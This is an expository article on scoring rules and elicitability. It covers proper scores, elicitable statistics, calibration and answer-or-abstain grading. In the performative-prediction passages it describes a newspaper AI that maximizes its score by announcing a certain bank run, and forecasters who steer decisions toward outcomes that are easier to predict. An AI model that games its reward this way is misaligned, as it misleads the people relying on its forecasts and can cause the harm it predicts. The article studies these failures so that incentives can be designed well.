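# Elicitability: What a Scoring Rule Can Reward a Forecaster for Reporting

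## Scoring rules and honest forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecast a numerical score based on what actually happened. Meteorologists first used scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists later adopted them to learn what people in experiments believe. When the score affects something the forecaster cares about, such as money or a place in a ranking, it gives the forecaster a reason to report one thing rather than another. Elicitability theory studies for which features of a forecaster's belief some scoring rule makes truthful reporting the best choice. This matters to AI developers because they reward systems for statements that people often cannot check.

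The forecaster may be a person or an AI system. Its belief is a probability distribution over whatever is uncertain, and its report may or may not match that belief. The scored outcome arrives later, and together with the report it determines the score, which is the forecaster's reward. Higher scores are better, so an error enters with a minus sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use the same convention in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Most newer papers use penalties instead, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and changing the sign converts between the two.

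### A forecast of rain

Suppose the forecaster believes that rain will fall tomorrow with probability 0.7 and reports a number $r$ between 0 and 1. One possible score is 1 minus the squared error, which is $1-(1-r)^2$ if it rains and $1-r^2$ if it stays dry. An honest report of 0.7 scores 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects a score of $0.7 \times 0.91 + 0.3 \times 0.51 = 0.79$. A report of 1 scores either 1 or 0, and its expected score is 0.70. In general, the expected score is $0.79-(r-0.7)^2$, so reporting any number other than 0.7 lowers it by the square of the distance from 0.7.

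Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened rewards exaggeration, though the rule looks sensible. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.7 on a wet day and 0.3 on a dry one, or 0.58 on average. Reporting 1 scores 0.70 on average. The expected score for a report of $r$ is $0.3+0.4r$, which is highest at $r=1$. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not therefore does best by claiming certainty, and the evaluator learns only which side of one half the forecaster's belief is on.

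The naive score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurs, also rewards dishonest reports when there are more than two outcomes. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a friend who believes the chances are 70% sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy. Her expected score is 0.54 if she reports this belief and 0.70 if she reports "100% sunny". Gneiting and Raftery show that the same problem arises with continuous quantities, since a forecaster whose belief is a standard normal distribution gets a higher expected score by reporting a uniform distribution over a narrow interval around its centre.

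### Strictly proper scores

Waghmare and Ziegel credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The requirement in its modern form goes as follows. Let the possible outcomes be numbered, let $r$ be the reported distribution and $q$ the belief, and write $S(r,i)$ for the score when outcome $i$ occurs. The expected score is

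$$\bar S(r,q)=\sum_i q_i\,S(r,i).$$

The score is strictly proper if, for every belief $q$, this sum is highest at $r=q$ and nowhere else. If other reports can tie with $r=q$ but never beat it, the score is merely proper, which is a weak guarantee. A constant score is proper. So is a score that gives 1 when the outcome the forecaster rated most likely happens and 0 otherwise. Under that score, the rain forecaster expects 0.70 from every report above one half, so it has no reason to prefer the honest one.

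Two strictly proper scores dominate practice. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is minus the squared distance between the reported distribution and the distribution that puts everything on what happened:

$$S(r,i)=-(1-r_i)^2-\sum_{j\neq i} r_j^2.$$

For rain or no rain, this equals minus twice the squared error, which differs from the score in the worked example only by a factor of two and a constant, neither of which changes a forecaster's best report. The logarithmic score, $S(r,i)=\ln r_i$, is the logarithm of the naive score, and taking the logarithm makes it strictly proper. The table gives expected scores for the forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7.

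| Report | 1 minus squared error | Naive score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

The last entry is specific to the logarithmic score, under which a forecaster loses without limit if it gives an event zero probability and the event happens. The logarithmic score also depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Neyman notes that, up to constants, it is the only proper score with this property. With just two outcomes, every proper score has the property, because one probability determines the other. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that cross-entropy, the standard training loss of large language models, is the logarithmic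 score with its sign reversed.

A strictly proper score stays strictly proper if an evaluator adds an amount that depends only on the outcome or multiplies the score by a positive constant. Multiplying by a factor that depends on the outcome can make it improper, as happens with the skill scores used in meteorology. A skill score is the forecaster's improvement in average score over a reference forecast, usually the local climate record, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For example, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and is scored by squared error on a single day, with a reference forecast of 0.2. The skill score divides the squared error by 0.64 if it rains and by 0.04 if it doesn't, so a dry-day error is weighted 16 times as heavily,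 and the forecaster's best report is about 0.13. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Straight lines and convex curves

The expected score is a weighted average whose weights are the forecaster's beliefs. Hold the report fixed and let the belief vary, and the expected score moves along a straight line (with more than two outcomes, a flat plane). In symbols, for any two beliefs $p$ and $q$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

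$$\bar S(r,\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q)=\lambda \bar S(r,p)+(1-\lambda)\bar S(r,q).$$

A forecaster's expected score is linear in their belief. It is the average of the scores for each possible outcome, weighted by the probabilities the forecaster assigns to them. However elaborate the forecaster's state of mind, it affects the expected score only through this average. Nearly everything known about what scores can and cannot elicit follows from this linearity.

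Linearity also explains the form of strictly proper scores. In the rain example, a report of 0.7 scores 0.51 if it stays dry and 0.91 if it rains, so its expected score is the line $0.51+0.40q$ for a forecaster who believes rain has probability $q$. Every other report has its own line, and the forecaster picks the report whose line is highest at $q$. The best expected score, as a function of $q$, is therefore the upper edge of a family of straight lines. This curve is convex, meaning that it can bend upwards but never downwards. For 1 minus the squared error, the curve is $G(q)=1-q+q^2$, and the line for the report 0.7 touches it only at $q=0.7$.

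The construction runs backwards as well. Start from any strictly convex curve $G$, one that has no straight stretches. When the forecaster reports $r$, draw the tangent to $G$ at $r$, pay the height of that tangent at $q=1$ if it rains, and pay its height at $q=0$ if it does not:

$$S(r,\text{rain})=G(r)+(1-r)\,G'(r),\qquad S(r,\text{dry})=G(r)-r\,G'(r).$$

If a forecaster believes $q$ and reports $r$, its expected score is the height at $q$ of the tangent to the curve at $r$. The curve lies above that tangent everywhere except at $r$, so the forecaster maximizes its expected score only by reporting $q$.

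No other strictly proper scores exist, apart from ones that break a technical condition on infinite payments. John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, gave the result in 1956 and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971; Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version. For any finite number of outcomes, a score is strictly proper if and only if

$$S(r,i)=G(r)+G'_i(r)-\sum_j r_j\,G'_j(r)$$

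for some strictly convex $G$, where $G'_i$ is the slope of $G$ in the direction of outcome $i$ (at a kink, any supporting slope will do). The curve of the logarithmic score is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The pay-if-likeliest score corresponds to a V with straight arms, and all reports on one arm share a tangent, which is where its ties come from.

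The vertical gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting. Under 1 minus the squared error, this loss is $(r-q)^2$, which depends only on the distance between $r$ and $q$. Under the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows steeply near 0 and 1. The choice of curve therefore matters a good deal for forecasters who are wrong, even though an honest, well-informed forecaster does best under all of them. For example, squared error penalizes reporting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.50 slightly more than reporting 0.001 when it is 0.01, whereas the logarithmic score penalizes the second mistake about 70 times as much as the first. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, and they see no way to avoid this.

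### A whole distribution or a single number

A forecaster's belief about whether it will rain tomorrow is a single probability, but a belief about how many millimetres will fall is a distribution over many amounts. An evaluator who asks for the whole distribution can use the continuous ranked probability score, which applies a quadratic score to the forecast probability of exceeding each possible threshold, such as 3 mm, and integrates the results over all thresholds. This score is strictly proper for the class of distributions with a finite mean.

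Most organisations ask forecasters for a single number rather than a full distribution. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) draws on surveys of businesses, which score these forecasts by squared error, absolute error or, very often, absolute percentage error. Strict propriety does not directly apply here, because a single number cannot equal a distribution. The evaluator can still hope that the best report equals a definite statistic of the distribution the forecaster believes, and the score determines which statistic.

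A score that depends on only one statistic of a reported distribution gives the forecaster no reason to report the rest honestly. For example, if the score is minus the squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the reported distribution, all distributions with the same mean get the same score. Gneiting and Raftery show that adding a penalty for spread makes the problem worse, because the forecaster then gets its best expected score by reporting its mean as a certainty, however uncertain it is. Statisticians have used a criterion of this form to choose between models.

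### What the theory assumes about the forecaster

The first assumption is that the forecaster wants only a high expected score. A risk-averse forecaster violates it. If the rain forecaster values a payment at its square root, so that a loss matters more than an equal gain, its best report under 1 minus the squared error falls from 0.70 to about 0.65, because a report nearer to 0.5 makes the payments for rain and no rain more equal. In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert derive the best report for a broad class of such preferences. Under constant absolute risk aversion, a standard type, it lies between the true belief and the belief at which the score's convex curve is lowest. They also show that an evaluator who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's risk aversion can build a score that keeps misreports as small as desired.

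An outside interest in the report can also distort it. Suppose an umbrella seller makes the rain forecast and gains $b$ for each unit increase in the forecast. Under 1 minus the squared error, the seller's best report moves from 0.7 to $0.7+b/2$. Even a small stake shifts the report, so the evaluator has to raise the payments until the stake is negligible by comparison.

The second assumption is that the report does not change the outcome. McCarthy stated it outright in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recall in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, and public forecasts often violate it. Oesterheld and colleagues use a newspaper's AI that announces the probability $p$ of a bank run to readers who may then withdraw their money. In their example the actual probability becomes

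$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Three forecasts of the probability of a bank run are self-fulfilling: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three are honest, so honesty alone does not settle which one the AI should announce. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.91. Announcing that a run is certain has the highest expected score, 0.946, because it makes a run happen with probability 0.946. That forecast is inaccurate, and it also makes the bank more likely to fail than any other forecast would.

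The failure is general, even though the polynomial example is contrived. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there is a world with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast in which some other report earns a higher score. Under fairly mild conditions on how reports affect outcomes, the best report is almost never honest. The forecaster gains both by being accurate and by making the world more predictable, and it trades one off against the other. How far its best report departs from honesty depends on how much it can influence the outcome. If that influence is bounded, a suitable score can bring the best report as close to honesty as desired on yes-or-no questions, but no score can do this for questions with three or more outcomes.

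Sometimes no honest forecast exists. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead officials to impose distancing, which prevents the cases, while a reassuring forecast leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. Boeken and colleagues propose asking instead for conditional forecasts of cases with and without distancing. If the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision, correct conditional forecasts exist, but ordinary scores still do not elicit them. Suppose the score is minus the squared error, and an official picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. If the true chances are 0.5 and 0.25, honest forecasts lead to the first action and an average score of −0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first action a chance of 0.2 steers the official to the second, where success is easier to predict, and scores about −0.19 on average. Nobody takes the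 first action, so no outcome can reveal that its forecast was false. One remedy the paper offers is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and correct the score for it. This requires several observations made under the same forecast, with at least two for each action.

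## Which statistics a score can elicit

An evaluator who asks for a single number needs to know which feature of the forecaster's belief that number represents. A property is a feature of a probability distribution, such as its mean or median. Let $\Gamma(p)$ be the value of the property for belief $p$, and let $S(r,y)$ be the score for report $r$ when the outcome is $y$. The score elicits the property if, for every belief $p$ the forecaster might hold, reporting $\Gamma(p)$ has a higher expected score under $p$ than any other report. A property is elicitable if at least one score elicits it.

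All distributions that share one value of a property form a level set of that property. For example, suppose one forecaster is certain of 5 mm of rain tomorrow, and another gives equal chances to 0 mm and 10 mm. Both distributions have a mean of 5 mm, so they are in the same level set of the mean.

### Mean, median and quantile

Suppose the forecaster believes that tomorrow will bring no rain with probability 0.40, 2 mm with probability 0.30, 10 mm with probability 0.25 and 30 mm with probability 0.05. The mean of this belief is 4.6 mm.

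If the score is minus the squared error, the expected score for a report $r$ splits into two parts. With $\mu$ for the mean of the belief,

$$\mathbb E\big[-(r-Y)^2\big]=-(r-\mu)^2-\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The report doesn't affect the variance, so the forecaster can only reduce the other term, which is smallest when the report is the mean. Reporting 4.6 mm has an expected score of about −50.0, compared with −56.8 for reporting 2 mm.

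If the score is minus the absolute error, consider what happens when the forecaster raises its report by a small amount. The error shrinks by that amount if the outcome lies above the report and grows by the same amount otherwise. The expected score therefore changes at the rate

$$P(Y>r)-P(Y\le r)=1-2P(Y\le r).$$

Raising the report improves the expected score as long as less than half of the probability lies at or below it. In the example, 40% of the probability lies at or below any report between 0 and 2 mm, and 70% lies at or below any report between 2 and 10 mm. The best report is therefore the median, 2 mm, with an expected score of −4.2. Reporting the mean gives an expected score of −5.24.

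An evaluator who wants some other quantile can penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. The $\alpha$-quantile is the number that the outcome stays at or below with probability $\alpha$. The tilted absolute error penalizes a report by $\alpha$ for every millimetre it falls below the outcome and by $1-\alpha$ for every millimetre it lies above. As the report $r$ increases, the expected score rises at the rate $\alpha-P(Y\le r)$, so the forecaster does best by raising its report until the probability at or below it reaches $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.9$, the penalty for an underestimate is nine times that for an overestimate of the same size, and the best report in the example is 10 mm.

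A distribution can have many medians. If the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, for instance, every report from 0 to 10 is a median and ties for the best expected score. Gneiting therefore lets a property take a set of values. Squared error fails for beliefs with a finite mean and an infinite variance, because every report then has an expected score of minus infinity. The evaluator can fix this by dropping the term $-y^2$, which depends only on the outcome. The remaining score, $2ry-r^2$, has expected value $2r\mu-r^2$, which is finite and highest at $r=\mu$.

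The same calculations explain what a statistical model learns when developers fit it to data. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, note that a sufficiently flexible model trained on squared error predicts the mean of the outcome given the inputs, while one trained on absolute error predicts the median. According to Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, the elicitable properties are exactly those that algorithms can estimate by minimizing an average penalty over a data set.

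### When the request and the score don't match

Gneiting showed in a simulation that grading forecasts without first naming the property to be forecast can give badly misleading results. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, each the square of a normally distributed quantity whose variance changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows each day's variance and reports the true mean. An "optimist" always reports 5, and a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. The table gives their average scores under four common error measures, negated so that higher is better. Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the report. The last row is for a forecaster who knows both the variance and which score applies.

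| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | −5.07 | −0.97 | −258,000 | −0.97 |
| Optimist | −22.73 | −4.35 | −1,396,000 | −0.87 |
| Pessimist | −7.61 | −0.96 | −14,000 | −19.24 |
| Best report for the score | −5.07 | −0.86 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the day's conditions, beats the statistician on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist beats her on relative error. She loses because she reports means, and of these measures only squared error elicits the mean. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which is only 0.455 times the mean because the distribution of the asset value has a long upper tail. Under relative error, the best forecast is 2.366 times the mean. Under percentage error, it is as close to zero as possible, because any sizeable forecast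 has an enormous percentage error when the asset value is near zero. The forecaster in the last row therefore reports 0.0000000001 every day.

A general result of Gneiting's explains which property percentage error elicits. If an evaluator multiplies a score by a positive weight that depends on the outcome, the new score elicits the same property of a different distribution, whose probabilities are the believed ones multiplied by their weights and rescaled to sum to 1. Percentage error is absolute error with weight $1/y$, so it elicits the median of the belief after reweighting heavily towards small outcomes. The result also explains the best report under the previous section's skill score for rain, whose weights of $1/0.64$ for rain and $1/0.04$ for no rain turn a belief of 0.7 into $1.09/(1.09+7.5)$, or about 0.13.

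Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either tell forecasters in advance which score will apply or ask for a named property and use a score that elicits it.

### Why level sets must be convex

Naming a property helps only if some score elicits it. An elicitable property always has convex level sets, meaning that if two distributions share a value of the property, every mixture of them also has that value. Many properties fail this test, so no score elicits them.

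The proof needs only the linearity of expected scores. Suppose that two beliefs $p$ and $q$ have the same value of the property, $r^*$, and that some score elicits the property. Then $r^*$ has a higher expected score than any other report $r$ under $p$, and also under $q$. For a mixture with weight $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar S\big(r^*,\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q\big)&=\lambda\bar S(r^*,p)+(1-\lambda)\bar S(r^*,q)\\
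&>\lambda\bar S(r,p)+(1-\lambda)\bar S(r,q)=\bar S\big(r,\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

So $r^*$ is also the only best report for the mixture, and since the score elicits the property, $r^*$ must be the mixture's value too.

If a coin toss will settle whether $p$ or $q$ describes tomorrow, and a forecaster would report 5 after either result, it has no reason to report anything else before seeing the coin. A score therefore cannot elicit a property that has the same value for $p$ and $q$ but a different value for a mixture of them.

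The mean passes this test, because mixing two distributions with mean 5 gives another with mean 5. Quantiles also pass. The variance fails, because a distribution certain to give 0 and one certain to give 1 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of them has variance 0.25.

Osband proved the result in 1985, in work that Gneiting called fundamental when it was still unpublished. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham rediscovered it in 2008, independently according to Finocchiaro and Frongillo's *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Real Properties*. Gneiting credits the 2008 paper with the word "elicitable".

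### From convex level sets back to a score

Convex level sets are necessary for any property to be elicitable, and they are also sufficient under some conditions. Lambert and his co-authors developed a geometric treatment for finitely many possible outcomes, and Finocchiaro and Frongillo state the resulting theorem. In that setting, a property that assigns one real number to each distribution in a convex set is elicitable if its level sets are convex, it is continuous (small changes in the belief cause only small changes in the value), and it is not constant on any open region of beliefs.

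A triangle illustrates the theorem when there are three possible outcomes, such as a dry day, light rain and heavy rain. Each point in the triangle is a belief, and each corner is certainty of one outcome. The level sets of a continuous elicitable property are straight segments across the triangle. If light rain means 1 cm and heavy rain means 2 cm, the level sets of the mean are parallel segments, and the one for a mean of 1 cm runs from the light-rain corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. The probability of heavy rain given that it rains is also elicitable, as long as the forecaster doesn't rule out rain. Its level sets are segments that fan out from the dry corner. A score that is zero on a dry day and equals the quadratic score on a wet one elicits it. Finocchiaro and Frongillo remark that, roughly speaking, every continuous elicitable property looks like one of these two cases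 if one zooms in far enough.

Steinwart and colleagues extended the theorem to outcomes that can take infinitely many values, such as an exact amount of rain. They assume that beliefs have bounded densities with respect to a fixed finite measure that is separable (a mild technical condition). The property must be real-valued and continuous in total variation, a standard distance between distributions. For any belief whose value isn't at an end of the property's range, arbitrarily small changes in the density must be able to raise the value and to lower it. Under these conditions, a property is elicitable if and only if its level sets are convex. Lambert had published a similar result for continuous densities in 2012, but Steinwart and colleagues found a serious error in his proof for infinite outcome sets and had to repair it by a different route.

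Convex level sets don't guarantee that a score can elicit a discontinuous statistic. The mode of a continuous quantity, the point where its density peaks, has convex level sets but can jump when the belief changes slightly. Frongillo and Waggoner credit Heinrich with showing in 2014 that no score elicits it.

The proof of the converse also shows how to build a score. Pick a threshold $t$ and divide the beliefs into those with a property value below $t$ and those with a value above $t$. When the level sets are convex and the property is continuous, both groups are convex as well, so a flat surface separates them. Any such surface consists of the beliefs at which some linear function of the belief equals zero, and a linear function of the belief is just the expected value of some function of the outcome. Call that function $V(t,y)$, with its sign chosen so that its expected value is positive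 when $t$ is too high and negative when $t$ is too low. The score is then

$$S(r,y)=-\int_{t_0}^{r}V(t,y)\,dt$$

for any fixed starting point $t_0$. As the report rises, its expected score increases until the report reaches the true value of the property and falls from there on. This gives more than elicitation requires. If two reports err in the same direction, the one further from the truth has the lower expected score.

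### Identification functions and Osband's principle

The function $V$ in this construction is an identification function, meaning its expected value is zero exactly when the report equals the true value of the property. For the mean, it is $V(r,y)=r-y$, because the expected value of $r-Y$ is zero only when $r$ is the mean. The table lists three identification functions and the scores the integral gives, omitting terms that depend only on the outcome. In the last row, $a$ and $b$ are any functions of the outcome, with $b$ positive.

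| Property | Identification function | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $r-y$ | $ry-\tfrac12r^2$ |
| $\alpha$-quantile | $1-\alpha$ if $y\le r$, otherwise $-\alpha$ | $\alpha r-\max(r-y,0)$ |
| Ratio $\mathbb E[a(Y)]/\mathbb E[b(Y)]$ | $r\,b(y)-a(y)$ | $r\,a(y)-\tfrac12r^2\,b(y)$ |

The scores for the mean and the quantile are equivalent to squared error and tilted absolute error, respectively. The score for the mean differs from squared error only by a factor of 2 and the dropped terms.

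Multiplying $V$ by a positive function of the report gives another identification function for the same property, and integrating that gives another score. Osband's principle says that, under mild smoothness conditions, nothing else works. Every score that elicits the property satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S(r,y)}{\partial r}=-h(r)\,V(r,y)$$

for some weight $h(r)\ge 0$ that doesn't depend on the outcome.

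To see why, fix a report $r$. The score's derivative has an expected value of zero under every belief whose true value is $r$, because $r$ is the best report for all of them. So does $V$. Both expected values are linear in the belief, and two linear functions that are zero on the same flat surface must be multiples of each other. The multiplier may depend on $r$ but not on the outcome.

For the mean, this gives a whole family of scores from one identification function:

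$$S(r,y)=-\int_y^r h(t)\,(t-y)\,dt.$$

- With $h(t)=2$, the score is minus the squared error.
- With $h(t)=1/t^2$, for quantities that are always positive, the score is $1+\ln(y/r)-y/r$.
- When the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, its mean is the probability of rain, and $h(t)=1/\big(t(1-t)\big)$ gives the logarithmic score.

For yes-or-no events, the weight $h$ is the second derivative of the convex curve $G$ from the previous section. For the mean of any quantity, if $\phi$ is a convex function with second derivative $h$, the integral equals $\phi(r)+\phi'(r)(y-r)-\phi(y)$, which is the negative of a Bregman function. Savage showed in 1971 that these are essentially the only scores that elicit the mean. He also showed that squared error is the only one, up to a constant factor, that depends just on the difference between the report and the outcome.

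The weight $h$ determines how heavily the score penalizes errors in different parts of the scale. If the true mean is $\mu$, a forecaster who reports $r$ loses $\int_\mu^r h(t)(t-\mu)\,dt$ in expectation. Under squared error, the penalty for reporting 10 when the mean is 20 is 100 times the penalty for reporting 1 when the mean is 2. With $h(t)=1/t^2$, both penalties are about 0.31. An evaluator who cares about proportional errors can therefore use this weight and still elicit the mean, which percentage error does not elicit.

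Weights also affect how easily a learning algorithm can find the best report. Such algorithms usually improve a report in small steps, and they work most reliably when the penalty is a convex function of the report, because a convex function has no false low points where the algorithm can get stuck. The score with $h(t)=1/t^2$ isn't convex, since its penalty curves downward once the report is more than twice the outcome. Finocchiaro and Frongillo prove that, with finitely many outcomes and under fairly mild smoothness conditions, every elicitable property has a weight that makes the penalty convex.

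The family for a quantile has the same structure. Replacing $r$ and $y$ in the tilted absolute error with $g(r)$ and $g(y)$, for any increasing function $g$, gives another score that elicits the same quantile. For example, the absolute error between logarithms also elicits the median. The evaluator can therefore choose the scale on which to measure errors.

### Testing whether forecasts are calibrated

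An identification function also lets an evaluator check a forecaster's record. The evaluator averages $V(v,y)$ over the outcomes on all the days when the forecaster reported a particular value $v$. If the reports were right, this average should be close to zero. For the mean, a result near zero implies that the outcomes on those days average about $v$. For the 0.9-quantile, it implies that about 90% of them were at or below $v$. Forecasts that pass this check for every reported value are calibrated.

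Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Someone who reports the long-run average rainfall every day is calibrated for the mean but gives no information specific to tomorrow. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which reports must also be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as winter days, coastal stations and days after a storm. Researchers introduced it to prevent models from being accurate for a population overall but systematically wrong about some groups of people in it.

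Multicalibration is possible for exactly the same properties as elicitation. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, attribute this result to a 2023 paper. Much of the reason is that elicitable properties have convex level sets. A calibration test groups the days with the same report, which mixes their distributions. If the property's level sets are convex, a mixture of distributions that all have value $v$ also has value $v$, so a perfect forecaster passes the test. The variance doesn't have convex level sets, and a perfect forecaster can fail. Suppose it is certain to rain on half of the days and certain to stay dry on the other half, and the forecaster knows which days are which. The variance of the rain indicator is 0 on each day, so the forecaster correctly reports 0 every time, but the variance over all of those days together is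 0.25.

Hu and colleagues study forecasters who predict one outcome at a time against an adversary who picks the outcomes. For each reported value, they average the identification function $V$ over the days with that report, weighting each day by a test function that may single out a group. They square each average, multiply it by the number of days with that report, and sum over all reported values. In their stricter "swap" version, the test function may differ for each reported value. Earlier work had an algorithm for any elicitable property whose total error over $T$ days grows like $\sqrt T$, but it was too slow for large collections of groups. Their algorithm runs efficiently given a suitable online learning method, and its error grows like $T^{1/3}$ even in the swap version. Both rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee also requires that $V$ not change too abruptly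 with the report.

### Choosing an answer from a list

Sometimes the forecaster must pick from a fixed list of answers rather than name a number. Lambert and Shoham study this case in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (2009). The payment depends on the chosen answer and on the outcome of an uncertain future event.

For a yes-or-no event, the evaluator can divide the probabilities from 0 to 1 into any intervals and elicit which one contains the forecaster's probability. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the forecaster thinks the chance of rain is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.6, or above 0.6. The following payments work.

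| Answer | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Above 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

A forecaster who believes $q$ expects the lowest, middle and highest answers to pay $0$, $q-0.2$ and $2q-0.8$. The lowest answer is best when $q$ is below 0.2, the middle one between 0.2 and 0.6, and the highest above 0.6. At exactly 0.2 or 0.6, two answers tie. No payments can avoid such ties, because expected payments change continuously with the belief.

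With three or more possible outcomes, it isn't enough for each answer's region of beliefs to be convex. Let $s_i$ be the list of payments for answer $i$, with one entry per outcome, and treat both $s_i$ and the belief $p$ as points in space. The expected payment is

$$p\cdot s_i=\tfrac12\|p\|^2-\tfrac12\big(\|p-s_i\|^2-\|s_i\|^2\big).$$

The term $\tfrac12\|p\|^2$ is the same for every answer, so the forecaster picks the answer with the smallest value of $\|p-s_i\|^2-\|s_i\|^2$. This is the squared distance from $p$ to the point $s_i$, minus a number specific to that point. The regions therefore form a power diagram. If the numbers $\|s_i\|^2$ are all equal, each belief goes to its nearest point and the power diagram is a Voronoi diagram.

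An abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* states that, for finitely many outcomes, payments that elicit an answer from a finite list exist if and only if the regions form a power diagram. Convex regions don't always form one. Suppose the triangle of beliefs about three outcomes has a small triangular region in the middle and three other regions around it. On the border between two outer regions, their answers have equal expected payments. If one extends the three such borders as straight lines, any point where two of them cross must also lie on the third, because if answers 1 and 2 have equal expected payments there and so do answers 2 and 3, then so do 1 and 3. The lines must therefore all meet at one point or all be parallel. If the borders twist around the middle like a pinwheel, the lines do neither, and no payments can elicit the answer even though all four regions are convex.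 Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, give a linear program that decides whether a given division into polyhedral regions is a power diagram.

### Answering or abstaining

One useful list contains all the possible answers to a question plus the option to abstain. Let the score be 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the forecaster gives its preferred answer a probability $c$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

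$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $c$ exceeds $t$. Abstaining always scores 0, so the forecaster does best by giving its most likely answer if its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining if it is below. For $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The table shows the expected score for answering at several confidence levels.

| Confidence | No penalty ($t=0$) | Wrong answer −1 ($t=0.5$) | Wrong answer −3 ($t=0.75$) |
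| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Tests that count only right answers don't penalize wrong ones, so a forecaster never does worse by guessing, however unsure it is. In 2025 researchers proposed grading language models with the $t/(1-t)$ penalty instead, so that a model would do better by admitting uncertainty than by guessing. This works only if the model knows $t$, because a confidence of 0.6 justifies an answer when $t=0.5$ but not when $t=0.75$. The evaluator also has to know which answers are right. Frongillo and Waggoner discuss the case of $t=0.5$, which they call the abstain property, as a target for machine-learning classifiers.

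The forecaster's choice to answer or abstain shows only which side of the threshold its confidence is on. At $t=0.75$, a forecaster that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. Using several thresholds narrows this down, and using all of them recovers the confidence itself. Multiplying the score by $1-t$ makes a right answer earn $1-t$ and a wrong one lose $t$. If the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this rescaled score is minus the identification function for the mean. When the forecaster reports a confidence $r$, we can treat it as answering at every threshold below $r$ and abstaining at every threshold above, and average the rescaled score over all thresholds between 0 and 1. A right answer then earns $r-\tfrac12r^2$ and a wrong one loses $\tfrac12r^2$. Apart from a constant that depends only on the outcome, this is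 $-\tfrac12$ times the squared error, so the best report is the forecaster's actual confidence, $r=c$. The expected score is then $\tfrac12c^2$, which increases with $c$, so the forecaster also does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely.

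## Statistics that no single-number score can elicit

The level-set test rules out some of the statistics evaluators most want, including variance (the usual measure of how uncertain a forecaster is) and expected shortfall (a common measure of how bad the worst cases could be). Evaluators can still get most of these statistics by asking for two or more numbers and scoring them together.

### The variance

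As the previous section showed, the variance fails the level-set test, so no score elicits it. For example, a distribution that is certain to give 0 and one that is certain to give 2 each have a variance of 0, but their even mixture has a variance of 1.

No single-number score can elicit the variance. Suppose a score makes 0 the best report for every forecaster who is certain of the outcome. Then 0 scores higher than any other report whatever the outcome, so it also has the highest expected score for forecasters who are uncertain, and the score rewards them for claiming certainty. Excluding certainties from the possible beliefs doesn't help. If a score makes 1 the best report for two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, it also makes 1 the best report for their even mixture, which has a variance of 2.

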